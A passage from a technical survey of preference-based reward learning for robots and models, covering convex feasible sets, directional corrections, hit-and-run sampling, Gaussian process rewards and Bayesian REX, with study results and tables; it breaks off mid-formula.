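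To do this, the teacher must know which candidates the learner has left. If someone else has also taught the learner, the teacher may waste comparisons on candidates the learner has already ruled out. Mirenzi and Admoni call this mismatch "drift" and measure it in bits. If the teacher's estimate of the feasible set is four times as large as the actual set, the drift is 2 bits. A comparison that the teacher expects to give 3 bits may then give only 1.

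To simulate drift, they had four teachers take turns giving two comparisons per turn, without seeing what the others had taught. The number of comparisons per feature rose from 0.8 to about 1.1, which is still fewer than when the learner chose its own questions.

The learner can reduce drift by showing the teacher a pair of trajectories that the learner already knows how to rank. One version of this message summarises the average of the learner's belief. It helped with 10 features, but with 20 or more it was no better than sending no message. The other version considers what the teacher probably thinks the learner knows, and picks the pair that best corrects that impression. It reduced the number needed to about 0.95 comparisons per feature.

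They then tested the messages with 101 people on the table-setting task from the first section. Each participant taught 8 of the 16 rounds in a block, alternating with a simulated second teacher whose lessons were hidden. Participants built both arrangements in each comparison themselves. The robot's final alignment was higher with the tailored messages than with no messages (p = 0.006) or average-based ones (p = 0.018). The effects were small, at 0.30 and 0.24 standard deviations of the within-participant differences.

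The alignment score also includes what the second teacher taught. When Mirenzi and Admoni counted only the regret removed in the participants' own rounds, the tailored messages still beat no messages (p = 0.038) but were not significantly better than the average-based ones (p = 0.48). In two other conditions the robot chose the questions, but Mirenzi and Admoni don't analyse these in the paper. The evidence that teachers need half as many comparisons as active learners therefore comes only from simulated teachers who knew the exact reward.

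## Storing and sampling a convex feasible set

To choose a good question, a program has to keep track of which parameters are consistent with the earlier answers. If the reward is linear and the answers are error-free, this feasible set is convex, and a list of inequalities describes it exactly. The program can use the list to check quickly whether a new question would rule out any parameters. Calculating how much of the set the question would rule out is far harder and requires random sampling beyond a few dimensions.

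### Keeping a list of inequalities

Each answer adds one inequality, w·ψ ≥ 0, with the sign of ψ flipped if the person picked B. The program only has to store ψ, so 100 answers about 10 features amount to 1,000 numbers. To check whether w is feasible, it computes 100 dot products and looks for a negative one. Storing the corners of the set would take far more space, since a cube in 30 dimensions has 60 flat sides but more than a billion corners.

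Several useful checks reduce to a linear program, which means finding the point where a linear function is largest, subject to linear inequalities. Standard solvers handle thousands of variables and inequalities. To find out whether any w agrees with all the answers, the program maximises a margin t subject to

w·ψᵢ ≥ t for every answer i, and −1 ≤ wⱼ ≤ 1 for every weight j

The largest margin can't be negative, because w = 0 always achieves t = 0. If it is positive, some w strictly agrees with every answer. If it is zero, every w either contradicts an answer or rates at least one pair as an exact tie. The weights are limited to a box instead of the unit ball because a linear program requires linear constraints. This doesn't change the result, since the feasible set is a cone and any ray from the origin passes through both shapes.

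To check a candidate question ψ, the program solves two linear programs that find the smallest and largest values of w·ψ over the feasible set. If the smallest value is zero, every feasible w rates A at least as highly as B, so the question is redundant. If the largest value is zero, every feasible w rates B at least as highly as A, and the question is again redundant. Otherwise, either answer removes part of the feasible set. These two linear programs are enough to apply the screening rule that Xie and colleagues proposed in 2025.

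Old answers can become redundant too. In the circle example from the first section, the first four answers were w₁ ≥ 0, w₂ ≥ 0, w₂ ≥ w₁ and 2.414w₁ ≥ w₂. The last two give 1.414w₁ ≥ 0, so w₂ ≥ w₁ ≥ 0, and the program can delete the first two without changing the feasible set.

These checks don't measure how much of the set a question would remove. A question that would remove half the set and one that would remove only a sliver both pass the redundancy test.

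### When answers conflict

A wrong answer doesn't always cause a visible conflict. Suppose the person in the circle example, whose true w is at 50 degrees, gets the third question wrong. The surviving arc becomes 0 to 45 degrees, which excludes the true w. If the program keeps halving the arc and she answers correctly, it shrinks to 22.5 to 45 degrees, then to 33.75 to 45, and so on, without her answers ever contradicting each other.

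The screening rule keeps the feasible set from becoming empty. It allows only questions for which the feasible parameters predict different answers, so some parameters will be consistent with whatever the person says. Conflicts can appear only within a batch, where the program chooses several questions before it receives any answers.

One end of the arc stays at 45 degrees, which is still a warning sign. After ten more halvings, the arc is 0.04 degrees wide and still touches the wrong cut. If every answer had been correct and the true w were equally likely to be anywhere in the arc, this would happen in about one in 1,000 sessions. The program can also test for errors by occasionally asking a question whose answer the current arc already implies. A question with its boundary at 47 degrees would expose the mistake immediately.

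When the answers conflict, a natural aim is to find the w that agrees with as many of them as possible. This problem is NP-hard in general. It is easy with two features, because 100 answers divide the circle into at most 200 arcs and the program can check each one. With ten features, 100 answers can divide the space into about 3.8 trillion regions.

Tolerating errors also makes the feasible set non-convex. Suppose one answer allows angles from −90 to 90 degrees, another allows 0 to 180, and at most one of them is wrong. The feasible parameters then cover the 270 degrees from −90 to 180, which is not a convex cone, so averaging two of them can give a w that is inconsistent with both answers.

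The problem becomes manageable again if the program minimizes the sum of penalties for how badly w violates each answer, instead of the number of violations. With a suitable penalty, such as the one implied by the Bradley-Terry model, the sum is a convex function of w, so local search can't get stuck at a poor local minimum.

### Corrections that cut through the current guess

*Learning from Human Directional Corrections* (Jin, Murphey and colleagues, 2020) uses a kind of feedback that lets the program place its cuts well without measuring the feasible set. A robot carries out the plan that is best under its current guess of the weights. A person watches and presses a key such as "up" or "left" when she wants the motion to change. The program uses only the direction of the correction, not its size.

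The robot minimises a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed. The assumption is that a small change to the plan in the direction the person indicates would lower its true cost. The cost is linear in the weights, so its rate of change in that direction is too. Requiring this rate to be negative restricts the weights to a half-space, as a comparison does.

The robot's plan is already optimal under its own guess, so a small push in any direction changes the plan's cost at a rate of zero. The boundary of the half-space is the set of parameters where that rate is zero, so it passes through the guess whichever key the person presses.

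In a comparison, the program chooses the boundary and the person chooses which side to keep. In a correction, the program chooses a point that the boundary must pass through, and the person determines the boundary's orientation and which side to keep. If the program always uses a point near the middle of the feasible set as its guess, the cut should be reasonably large whatever correction the person gives.

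A correction is equivalent to comparing the robot's plan with a slightly altered copy. The two would look nearly identical side by side, so the person might not be able to choose between them. She avoids this difficulty by naming the change she wants.

Earlier methods for learning from corrections used the size of the push as well as its direction. They assumed that the corrected motion was better than the original. This is hard to achieve when the robot is near the desired motion, because a large push overshoots. But half of all possible directions satisfy Jin and colleagues' assumption at any distance from the desired motion. If the cost has several local minima, the person's corrections must all point towards the same one.

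### Which centre to use

The natural point to cut through is the centroid, the average of all points in the set. A cut through the centroid doesn't always halve the volume. In a triangle, for example, a line through the centroid parallel to one side divides the area into 4/9 and 5/9.

A cut through the centroid can remove the smallest share of the volume when the set is a cone and the cut is parallel to its base. The triangle is the two-dimensional case. In d dimensions, the centroid of a cone lies d/(d + 1) of the way from the tip to the base, so the smaller cone between the tip and the cut holds (d/(d + 1))ᵈ of the volume. This share falls towards 1/e as d grows, so a cut through the centroid of any convex set leaves at most 1 − 1/e of the volume, or about 63 percent.

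But computing the centroid exactly can be #P-hard, and estimating it can take many random samples, as Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*. Like Jin and colleagues, they instead use the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the set.

An ellipsoid is a unit ball that has been stretched by a matrix B and moved to a centre c. For an inequality a·w ≤ b, the largest value of a·w anywhere on the ellipsoid is a·c + |Ba|. The ellipsoid therefore fits inside the set if

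a·c + |Ba| ≤ b for every inequality

The program looks for the c and B that satisfy these conditions and give the largest volume. This is a convex optimisation problem, which standard software solves efficiently. Solving it requires no random samples, and the program can drop redundant inequalities to keep the problem small.

The centre of the largest ball that fits inside the set is even easier to compute, but there is no useful guarantee on how much of the set a cut through it removes. In a rectangle 10 units long and 1 unit wide, the largest ball can sit at one end, where a cut through its centre, parallel to the short sides, could remove only 5 percent of the area.

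Jin and colleagues use a guarantee from earlier work that a cut through the ellipsoid's centre leaves at most 1 − 1/d of the volume. The table compares the number of cuts needed to reduce the volume a millionfold when d = 10.

| Type of cut | Largest share that can remain | Cuts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact halving | 0.50 | 20 |
| Through the centroid | 0.63 | 31 |
| Through the ellipsoid's centre | 0.90 | 132 |

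When d = 10, a millionfold reduction in the set's volume makes it only about four times narrower on average. As before, d counts only the weights that remain free once the scale is fixed. Jin and colleagues fix the scale by including a cost term that has no adjustable weight.

The ellipsoid guarantee can't be right for d = 2, where it would mean that each cut removes at least half of the area. The largest ellipse inside a triangle is centred on the centroid, and we have already seen a cut through that point that leaves 5/9 of the area. A triangle can easily arise, because a diagonal cut turns a square starting set into one. The example doesn't contradict the guarantee for d = 3 or more, where the corresponding cut leaves less than 1 − 1/d of the volume.

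### Teaching a cost with three or four corrections

Jin and colleagues first tested the method with simulated corrections. Their upper bound on the number of corrections was 55 for a pendulum with four weights to learn and 83 for a two-jointed robot arm with five. The learned weights converged to the true ones in both cases. In a comparison on the pendulum, the weights converged after about 20 corrections, but the robot's motion converged after only about 10.

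Seventeen volunteers then taught robots in two computer games. In one, a robot arm with five weights to learn had to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. In the other, a quadrotor with seven weights to learn had to fly through a gate and land. The program had no information about the obstacle or the gate. Each person played five rounds of each game with directional corrections and five with an earlier method that also used the size of each correction.

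| Game | Success, direction only | Success, with size | Corrections, direction only | Corrections, with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | 98% | 80% | 3.7 | 11.2 |
| Quadrotor | 94% | 82% | 3.3 | 12.2 |

The correction counts are averages over successful rounds. All four differences are statistically significant, but the interface may explain part of them. The program measured the size of a push by how long the person held down a key, which is an awkward way to express force.

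One round of the arm game shows how the cuts work. The guess started in the middle of the box, at (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0, 0.25). The fourth weight, which multiplies the angle of the second joint, could range from −3 to 3. When the participant pressed "left", which applied a torque to that joint, the guess for the fourth weight moved to −1.5, the middle of the lower half of its range. Pressing "left" again moved it to about −2. Pressing "down" then moved the guess for the second weight from 0 to 1.48, and the arm reached the target.

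Three or four corrections are too few to determine the weights precisely. Even if each had removed half of the volume, four cuts would leave a five-dimensional set with about 57 percent of its original width, and three would leave a seven-dimensional set with about 74 percent. The robots succeeded because many different weights produced an acceptable path, as in Wilde and colleagues' driving task.

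Jin and colleagues also tried the method on a real quadrotor. A person who had practised on the game used three corrections to teach it to fly through a gate. During the third flight the quadrotor stopped automatically to avoid a collision, but the person had already pressed a key, so the program could still use that correction. This was a single run by one person, so it shows only that the method can work on a real robot.

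### Learning where a robot must not go

Xie and colleagues apply the same idea to safety constraints in their 2024 study. The robot knows the cost of its task but not which motions the person considers unsafe. A motion is safe if

φ₀ + θ₁φ₁ + … + θᵣφᵣ ≤ 0

where the φs are features of the motion and the program has to learn the r weights in θ. The robot repeatedly plans a short way ahead, carries out the first action and plans again. Its planning cost includes a penalty that grows without limit as the left-hand side approaches zero, so it keeps away from the boundary of the region it considers safe.

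Each correction now gives two half-spaces. As before, the correction must lower the true planning cost, including the penalty, which gives a half-space whose boundary passes through the current guess. The second half-space comes from assuming that people correct a robot before it becomes unsafe, since steering a car after it has crashed does little good. The current plan must therefore still be safe under the true θ, which gives another linear inequality.

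A feasible set with a small volume can still allow a large error, but the guarantee doesn't require the set to become narrow in every direction. It assumes that every parameter in some small ball would satisfy the person, and that no correction cuts into this ball. The feasible set then always contains the ball, so its volume can't fall below the ball's. If the program kept guessing wrongly, the cuts would eventually reduce the volume below that limit, so at least one guess must be acceptable before then.

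On a simulated pendulum with two parameters, the method took an average of 11.8 corrections to get within 0.02 of the true values. A method that treated each correction as the exact gradient of the cost took 240. Choosing a random feasible point instead of the ellipsoid's centre took 11.9, varied more between runs, and was about 25 percent slower to compute. Two parameters are too few to show how the methods compare in higher dimensions.

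The pendulum is also the case where the 1 − 1/d guarantee fails. Xie and colleagues calculate a limit of 17.3 corrections and report that all ten test runs converged within 17. Their calculation omits a factor of π that appears in their formula, and including it would lower the limit to 15.6. The agreement between 17.3 and 17 is therefore not evidence for the guarantee.

On a robot arm with five parameters, the method took 25 to 30 corrections to get within 0.2 of the true values. The formula's upper bound is 69, and shrinking the starting box to the volume of the acceptable ball would take about 22 exact halvings. In practice, central cuts can come much closer to halving the set than the guarantee suggests, although each correction here makes two cuts.

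Fifteen people then taught two simulated robots and a real one.

| Task | Success rate | Corrections per successful trial |
|---|---|---|
| Fly a drone through a gate | 89% | 15.7 |
| Move a robot hand through a slot | 89% | 16.5 |
| Pour water with a real robot arm | 84% | 6.9 |

In the pouring task, the arm had to pour more than 50 grams of water into a sink as it moved past. These studies had no comparison method, so they show that people can use the system but not that it works better than alternatives. Each update in the simulated games took about 0.15 seconds, short enough for people to correct the robot while it was moving.

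The drone learned the gate's boundary accurately near the top edge but not near the bottom. All its targets were above the gate, so it kept drifting upwards and people mostly corrected it near the top. A drone sent to a target below the gate would fail, even though the person had been satisfied with the training flights.

Wrong corrections were the main cause of failure. In one trial, a participant pressed "up" by mistake at the start and couldn't undo the effect with later corrections. Averaging several corrections before each cut reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Xie and colleagues suggest relaxing the inequalities slightly or filtering out suspicious corrections, and leave both to future work.

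They do provide a test for a starting box that doesn't contain the true parameters, which makes the feasible set shrink towards the edge of the box. When they set the upper limit of both pendulum parameters to 0.8, although the true values were 0.6 and 1, the guess moved to the edge and the program stopped after seven corrections. But the test measures only the distance to the edge of the original box. After a wrong correction, the set would shrink towards that cut, which is usually inside the box, so the test could easily miss the error. Checking whether the guess is pressed against the box's edge or any earlier cut would cover both cases.

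### Central cuts with comparisons

A comparison's boundary passes through a point c only if c·ψ = 0, meaning the two trajectories are equally good under c. The guarantees for central cuts therefore apply only if the environment can produce two trajectories that are equally good under the centre of the feasible set.

If trajectories can vary continuously, pairs that tie under c are usually available. Suppose that under c, B is better than A and C is worse than A. Gradually changing B into C must at some point produce a trajectory that ties with A. In a grid world or a fixed pool of trajectories, the program may have to use a pair whose boundary only passes near c. This matters little if c is the centroid. If the boundary misses the centroid by t standard deviations of the set in the direction of ψ, at most 1 − 1/e + t of the volume can remain, so a miss of 0.1 standard deviations raises the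 limit from 63 to 73 percent.

Two identical trajectories satisfy the condition c·ψ = 0, so the program must also favor pairs whose rewards differ clearly under most of the feasible weights.

If the program can estimate volumes, it can look for a question that splits the set evenly and doesn't need a centre. An ellipsoid is useful when sampling is too slow, because it guarantees progress without an estimate of how much of the set each question would remove.

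### Why volume is hard to compute

Computing the exact volume of a set defined by linear inequalities is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Counting solutions is at least as hard as finding out whether one exists.

Computing the volume of the feasible set can involve counting. Suppose n weights lie between 0 and 1, and each answer reveals which of two weights is larger. The cube of possible weights divides into n! regions of equal volume, one for each order of the weights, so the volume of the feasible set is the number of orders consistent with the answers, divided by n!. With three weights and the answers w₁ ≤ w₂ and w₁ ≤ w₃, two of the six orders remain, so the volume is 1/3. No known method counts the remaining orders efficiently in every case when there are many weights and answers.

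The program needs only a rough estimate, which it can get by counting how many of 1,000 independent samples from the feasible set rank A first. If the true split is even, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, regardless of the number of features, but the samples are difficult to obtain.

The simplest method is rejection sampling, which draws points from the original hypothesis space and keeps those that satisfy every inequality. After the set has been halved 30 times, only about one draw in a billion is kept, so collecting 1,000 samples takes about a trillion draws. In ten dimensions, those 30 halvings make the set only eight times narrower, so rejection sampling becomes impractical long before the weights are known precisely.

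Keeping a fixed list of candidates, often called particles, fails even sooner. After the set has been halved ten times, only about one of 1,000 particles is left. A soft belief has a similar problem, because a few particles end up with nearly all of the weight. Copying the remaining particles restores their number but adds no new candidates, so the program has to move the copies to new points in the set.

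### One step of hit-and-run

Hit-and-run is a random walk that never leaves the feasible set. Starting from a feasible w, it repeats three steps:

1. Pick a random direction u, with all directions equally likely.
2. Find the chord, the part of the line w + tu that lies inside the set.
3. Move to a point chosen uniformly along the chord.

The inequalities give the ends of the chord directly. Each one requires w·ψᵢ + t(u·ψᵢ) ≥ 0. If u·ψᵢ is positive, t must be at least −(w·ψᵢ)/(u·ψᵢ), and if u·ψᵢ is negative, t must be at most that value. The ends of the chord are the largest lower limit and the smallest upper limit, including the limits set by the ball or box.

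For example, after four answers on the circle, the inequalities that still matter are w₂ ≥ w₁ and 2.414w₁ ≥ w₂. Suppose the walk is inside the unit disc at (0.5, 0.8) and the random direction is horizontal, so only w₁ changes. The first inequality requires w₁ ≤ 0.8 and the second requires w₁ ≥ 0.33. The disc requires w₁ ≤ 0.6, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. The program therefore picks the new w₁ uniformly between 0.33 and 0.6.

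In the long run, the walk visits regions of equal volume equally often. The line through any two points in the set gives the same chord whichever point the walk starts from, so a move from one to the other is as likely as the reverse. Because of this symmetry, if the current point is uniformly distributed over the set, the next one is too.

Each step takes a few multiplications for each number in the list of inequalities. With 100 answers and 10 features, that is a few thousand multiplications, which a computer does in microseconds. Every hit-and-run move also stays inside the set, while the adaptive Metropolis walk of the 2017 method has to reject any proposal that lands outside it.

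The walk needs a feasible starting point, which the first linear program in this section provides. After a new answer, the old samples that remain feasible are better starting points. An even cut leaves about half of them, already spread across the new set, so short walks from these points can replace the rest.

### Long, thin sets and the number of steps

Hit-and-run moves slowly through a long, thin set. In a strip 100 units long and 1 unit wide, most random directions point across the strip, so most chords are short. The walk makes a long move only when the direction is nearly parallel to the strip.

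The remedy is to round the set before sampling. The program applies a linear transformation that makes the set about equally wide in every direction, runs the walk on the transformed set, and maps the samples back. A linear transformation scales all volumes by the same factor, so the samples remain uniform. The program can estimate the transformation from the spread of earlier samples, or use the matrix B of the largest inscribed ellipsoid.

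László Lovász and Santosh Vempala proved that hit-and-run gets close to a uniform sample from a well-rounded convex set in a number of steps roughly proportional to d³. Without rounding, the number also grows with the square of the ratio between the set's longest and shortest dimensions. The bound leaves out logarithmic factors and a very large constant, so it shows how the number of steps grows but not how long to run the walk. In practice, people start several walks from different points and check that they give similar results.

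Doubling the number of features multiplies the steps in this bound by eight. Learning twice as many weights to the same precision also requires about twice as many answers, so each step involves twice as many inequalities. Each inequality has twice as many numbers, so a step takes four times as long. The total work per sample therefore grows 32-fold.

### Sampling from a noisy belief

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the program must sample from a belief instead of a set. If the reward is linear and the belief starts out uniform over a ball or box, the belief stays log-concave, and the same methods work with one change. Hit-and-run finds the chord using only the ball or box, then samples a point on it with density proportional to the belief instead of uniformly.

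Suppose the chord runs from t = −1 to t = 1, and the person has answered one question, for which the chance of her answer is 1/(1 + e^(−2t)) along the chord. That chance is 88 percent at t = 1 and 12 percent at t = −1, so the walk lands in the half where t is positive about 72 percent of the time. After many answers, the belief along the chord is a product of such curves, which still has only one peak region and is therefore easy to sample from. Lovász and Vempala's roughly cubic bound also covers log-concave distributions, provided the program has rounded them.

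Whether the belief is log-concave depends on how the person's mistakes are modeled. Suppose the person picks the wrong trajectory on 10 percent of questions, however obvious the right answer is. Each answer multiplies the weight of every w that agrees with it by 0.9 and the weight of every w that disagrees by 0.1. The belief in a w is then proportional to 9 raised to the number of answers it agrees with. Finding the peak of this belief means finding the w that agrees with the most answers, which is the NP-hard problem from earlier in this section. The belief can also have many separate peaks, and a random walk may get stuck on one of them.

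The Bradley-Terry model avoids this by assuming that people rarely make obvious mistakes, which makes it sensitive to slips such as pressing the wrong button. If β w·ψ = 6 under the true w, the model gives her only a 0.25 percent chance of picking the worse trajectory. A single slip on that question makes the true w about 200 times less likely relative to a w that rates the two trajectories equally. Under the constant error rate, one answer can change the relative likelihood of two parameter vectors by at most a factor of 9, but the Bradley-Terry model is much easier to sample from.

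Even for a log-concave belief, the cubic bound becomes too large to be practical with many parameters. The factor d³ is 1,000 for ten dimensions and a billion for 1,000 dimensions, not counting the computation in each step. A neural network can have far more than 1,000 parameters, and its feasible set generally isn't convex, so Xie and colleagues search for feasible network weights by optimisation instead.

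## Nonlinear rewards with a tractable belief: Gaussian processes, frozen features and ensembles

A reward can be nonlinear in a trajectory's features and still have a convex feasible set, as long as each comparison is a linear condition on the numbers the program learns. These numbers can be the rewards of individual trajectories or the weights in the last layer of a neural network, instead of weights on hand-made features.

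### A belief about the reward of every trajectory

Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, had people teach a robot a version of mini-golf with eight targets. Each person gave the targets scores from 2 to 9, which were hidden from the robot, and the robot could vary only the speed and angle of its shot. As in the table-setting task, a reward that is linear in these two features is highest at an extreme, so a target in the middle could never be the best. Adding the distance to each target as a feature would solve this, but the robot wasn't given the targets' locations.

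They therefore treated the rewards of the trajectories themselves as the unknowns. If f(A) is the reward of shot A, the answer "A" means f(A) − f(B) ≥ 0, which is a half-space in the space of all possible lists of rewards. On its own, this constraint gives no information about any other shot. A Gaussian process supplies the missing link by assuming that similar trajectories have similar rewards. It is a probability distribution over functions in which the rewards of any finite list of trajectories follow a joint normal distribution. A formula called the kernel determines how strongly the rewards of two trajectories are correlated:

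k(A, B) = exp(−θ |φ(A) − φ(B)|²)

Bıyık and colleagues fix the reward of one arbitrary trajectory at zero, because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the comparisons.

With θ = 1, two shots whose features are 0.5 apart have a correlation of 0.78, and two shots that are 2 apart have a correlation of 0.02. Suppose the person prefers A to a very different shot B. The estimated reward of a shot 0.5 away from A then rises 78 percent as much as A's, while the estimate for a shot far from both barely changes. The designer still has to choose the features and a suitable θ, but no longer has to guess the shape of the reward.

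### Replacing the belief with a bell curve

To allow for mistakes, the method uses a probit model, which replaces the logistic curve of the Bradley-Terry model with the very similar cumulative normal curve Φ:

P(A preferred) = Φ((f(A) − f(B)) / (√2 σ))

The noise level σ corresponds to 1/β. After one answer, the belief is a normal distribution multiplied by this curve. The product is not a normal distribution, and it has no convenient formula when there are many answers.

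The Laplace approximation replaces the belief with a normal distribution. The program finds the most probable list of rewards, measures how sharply the logarithm of the belief curves downwards there, and uses the normal distribution with the same peak and curvature. Both Φ and the original normal distribution are log-concave, so the search for the peak can't get stuck at a lower one.

To check the approximation on a single comparison, suppose the belief about f(A) − f(B) starts with a mean of 0 and a variance of 2, that 2σ² = 1, and that the person picks A. The exact belief then has a mean of 0.92 and gives A an 80 percent chance of having the higher reward. The Laplace approximation has a mean of 0.77 and gives A a 77 percent chance. Both values are slightly too low because the approximation is centered on the peak of the exact belief, whose mean lies to the right of that peak. Bıyık and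 colleagues mention a more accurate alternative, expectation propagation, but choose the Laplace approximation because it is faster.

With N comparisons, the program works with a 2N × 2N matrix, which has one row and one column for each trajectory shown. Its size depends on the number of comparisons, not the number of parameters, because a Gaussian process has no fixed set of parameters. For 200 comparisons, the matrix has 160,000 entries, and a computer can invert it in a fraction of a second. For 20,000, it has 1.6 billion entries, and inverting it takes about a million times as much work. The method therefore suits a person who answers a few dozen questions, but not a company that collects hundreds of thousands of answers.

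Information gain also needs a new formula. With a linear reward, one sampled w gives the reward of every trajectory, but a function sampled from a Gaussian process has to be evaluated jointly at all the trajectories under consideration. Bıyık and colleagues derive an approximation that needs only the means and variances. When the two trajectories have the same expected reward, it reduces to

information gain ≈ 1 − √(c / (c + 2g)), with c = π ln(2) σ²

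where g is the variance of the difference in reward. If the trajectories are identical, g = 0 and the gain is zero, so the method avoids the trivial query that defeated volume removal. If g = 8σ², the gain is about 0.65 bits.

### Results with simulated and real users

The simulations used the Driver and Tosser tasks, with true rewards either linear or quadratic in the features. When the reward was quadratic, the Gaussian process learned better than an actively trained linear model. The linear model learned faster at first when the reward was linear, but the Gaussian process caught up. Questions chosen by information gain also led to faster learning than random ones.

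Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2023) extended this work in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization*, adding the Swimmer task, where the ten features were averages of the robot's raw states and actions. When the true reward was linear, the Gaussian process still performed worse than the linear model after 200 questions. This is a drawback of its flexibility, because each answer gives information only about trajectories similar to those compared, and similar trajectories become scarcer as features are added.

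Choosing a question took about 83 seconds on each of the three tasks because the program had to score all of the roughly 500,000 pairs in a pool of 1,000 trajectories. Bıyık and colleagues stopped at 200 questions because continuing would have taken too long. They also tested a shortcut for cases where the goal is only to find the best trajectory. One option in each question is the trajectory with the highest expected reward so far, so the program searches only for the other. This reduced the time to 0.12 seconds per question. On Swimmer, the shortcut had the lowest regret, measured as the reward lost by using the predicted best trajectory, throughout the 200 questions. On Driver, it also had the lowest regret at first, but the full search eventually found better trajectories because it also explored regions that had looked unpromising.

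Ten people took part in the mini-golf study. Each answered 15 questions from each of three methods, plus five random test questions.

| Method | Test answers predicted correctly | Rating of the final shot (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, chosen questions | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 62% | 5.1 |
| Linear reward, chosen questions | 62% | 3.4 |

The first method was significantly better than the other two on both measures (p < 0.05). Comparing the first two rows is more informative about active learning, since both methods use the same reward model. The linear model was bound to do poorly in a game where the best target could be in the middle. Random questions with a suitable model led to a higher average rating than well-chosen questions with the linear model.

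### Sampling only the last layer of a network

A Gaussian process still needs a short list of features, but a game screen has thousands of pixels. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) introduces Bayesian REX, which learns the features with a neural network and then freezes them.

The network turns each stack of four game frames into 64 numbers, φ(s). Its last layer multiplies these numbers by weights w and adds them up to give the reward of that moment, w·φ(s). After training, the program freezes every layer except the last. The reward of a whole trajectory is then

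R(trajectory) = w·φ(s₁) + w·φ(s₂) + … = w·(φ(s₁) + φ(s₂) + …)

The sum in brackets doesn't depend on w, so the program computes it once for each trajectory and stores the 64 numbers. The reward is then linear in known features, and the belief has the same form as in the 2017 driving simulator.

The stored sums make sampling fast. Suppose there are 12 trajectories of 1,000 steps each. If each sample changed all the network's weights, the program would have to run the network 12,000 times per sample, or 1.2 billion times for 100,000 samples. With frozen features, it runs the network 12,000 times in total, and each sample then takes about 12 × 64 = 768 multiplications to compute all 12 rewards. The program uses a Metropolis random walk like the one in the 2017 method, except that it rescales each proposed w to length 1 and uses the Bradley-Terry model as the likelihood.

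In 2020, Brown and colleagues drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop. An older Bayesian method, which finds the best behaviour for each candidate reward, would have needed more than ten hours of training on a graphics processor to draw one.

The quality of the features is crucial, and the 66 preferences from ranking 12 trajectories are too few to learn them from. A network trained only on these preferences could latch onto accidental differences between the trajectories. Brown and colleagues therefore also trained it to do other tasks that require no labels:

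- reconstruct the frames from the 64 numbers
- predict the next state from the current state and the action
- work out which action led from one state to the next
- estimate how much time separates two states

Training on these tasks together with the preferences gave better results than either alone.

The experiments used five Atari games. The method received 12 mediocre demonstrations ranked by true score, but not the scores. The table compares the average score of an agent trained on the mean of the sampled rewards with the average scores of two earlier methods. T-REX fits a single reward to the same rankings, while GAIL imitates demonstrations without using preferences.

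| Game | Best demonstration | Bayesian REX | T-REX | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,505 | 3,336 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 391 | 221 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 488 | 587 | 0.3 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 735 | 747 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,119 | 1,033 | 370 |

Bayesian REX outscored the best demonstration in all five games and T-REX in three, although the differences from T-REX on Seaquest and Space Invaders were small compared with the variation between runs. Using the mean of the samples mattered a great deal on Enduro, where an agent trained on the single most probable reward scored only 135. The rankings came from the true scores, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works when people make mistakes in their rankings.

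### Using the belief to catch a false reward

A set of samples can also show when the learned reward is unreliable. For each behaviour, the program can calculate the total reward under every sampled w and report the average and a pessimistic figure, such as the 5th percentile.

In the Beam Rider demonstrations, better players survived longer, so it was hard to infer whether the person valued good play or long games. Brown and colleagues tested this with an agent that did nothing until the emulator timed out after nearly 100,000 steps. Its true score was zero, but its average predicted reward was 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best ordinary agent they tested. However, the 5th percentile of its predicted reward was −1,557, compared with 31.5 for the ordinary agent, because the sampled reward functions differed on whether each idle moment was slightly good or slightly bad.

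The test was less successful on Breakout, where the idle agent never released the ball. The next table shows the predictions before and after Brown and colleagues added two trajectories to the ranking, the idle agent's at the bottom and a trained agent's at the top.

| Agent | True score | Average, before | 5th percentile, before | Average, after | 5th percentile, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
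| Weak player | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Better player | 41.2 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 26.3 | 17.1 |
| Trained on the most probable reward | 401.0 | 98.2 | −370.2 | 606.8 | 289.1 |
| Idle | 0 | 41.2 | 1.0 | −5.0 | −13.5 |

Before the addition, ranking by the 5th percentile put the idle agent above the weak player and the best agent last. The samples disagreed about the best agent because it reached parts of the game that no demonstration had shown. Adding two more ranked trajectories put all four agents in the right order. Brown and colleagues picked these trajectories by hand, but the result shows that it can be useful to ask about behaviour whose learned reward is high but uncertain.

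### What frozen features hide

The samples from Bayesian REX differ only in their last-layer weights, so the belief doesn't account for the different features that another training run might have produced. It can therefore put high probability on a reward that depends on chance differences in training.

Frozen features also limit the hypothesis space before the person answers any questions. Suppose a network has learned features for the duration and price of a commute but none for time on a ferry. If two routes differ only in ferry time, their feature difference is zero, and every w predicts a 50 percent chance of either answer. Asking the person to compare them therefore has zero information gain, so a program that chooses questions by information gain will never ask that question.

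The error can also spread to the weights of features that the network does have. Suppose the ferry routes are usually faster, but the person avoids them because she gets seasick. The program can fit her choices only with a weight that implies she doesn't mind a longer journey. More answers of this kind narrow the belief around the wrong weight. A poor fit may show up as answers that no w predicts well, but the belief's width alone doesn't reveal it.

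### An ellipsoid for a language model's reward

Reward models for language models have a similar structure. The trajectory is a written response. A large network turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a last layer, or head, turns the embedding into a reward.

If the embedding has 4,096 numbers and the head is linear, the feasible set for its weights is still convex, but sampling from it is impractical. The cubic bound for hit-and-run is about 4,096³, or 7 × 10¹⁰, steps, ignoring constants. It is much easier to approximate the belief by an ellipsoid, using the Laplace approximation on the head's weights. The covariance matrix of the resulting normal distribution has about 17 million entries, which take up less than 70 megabytes.

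Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, use this idea to choose comparisons. The curvature of the log-likelihood around the best estimate of w is given by a matrix called the Fisher information:

M = p₁(1 − p₁) ψ₁ψ₁ᵀ + p₂(1 − p₂) ψ₂ψ₂ᵀ + …

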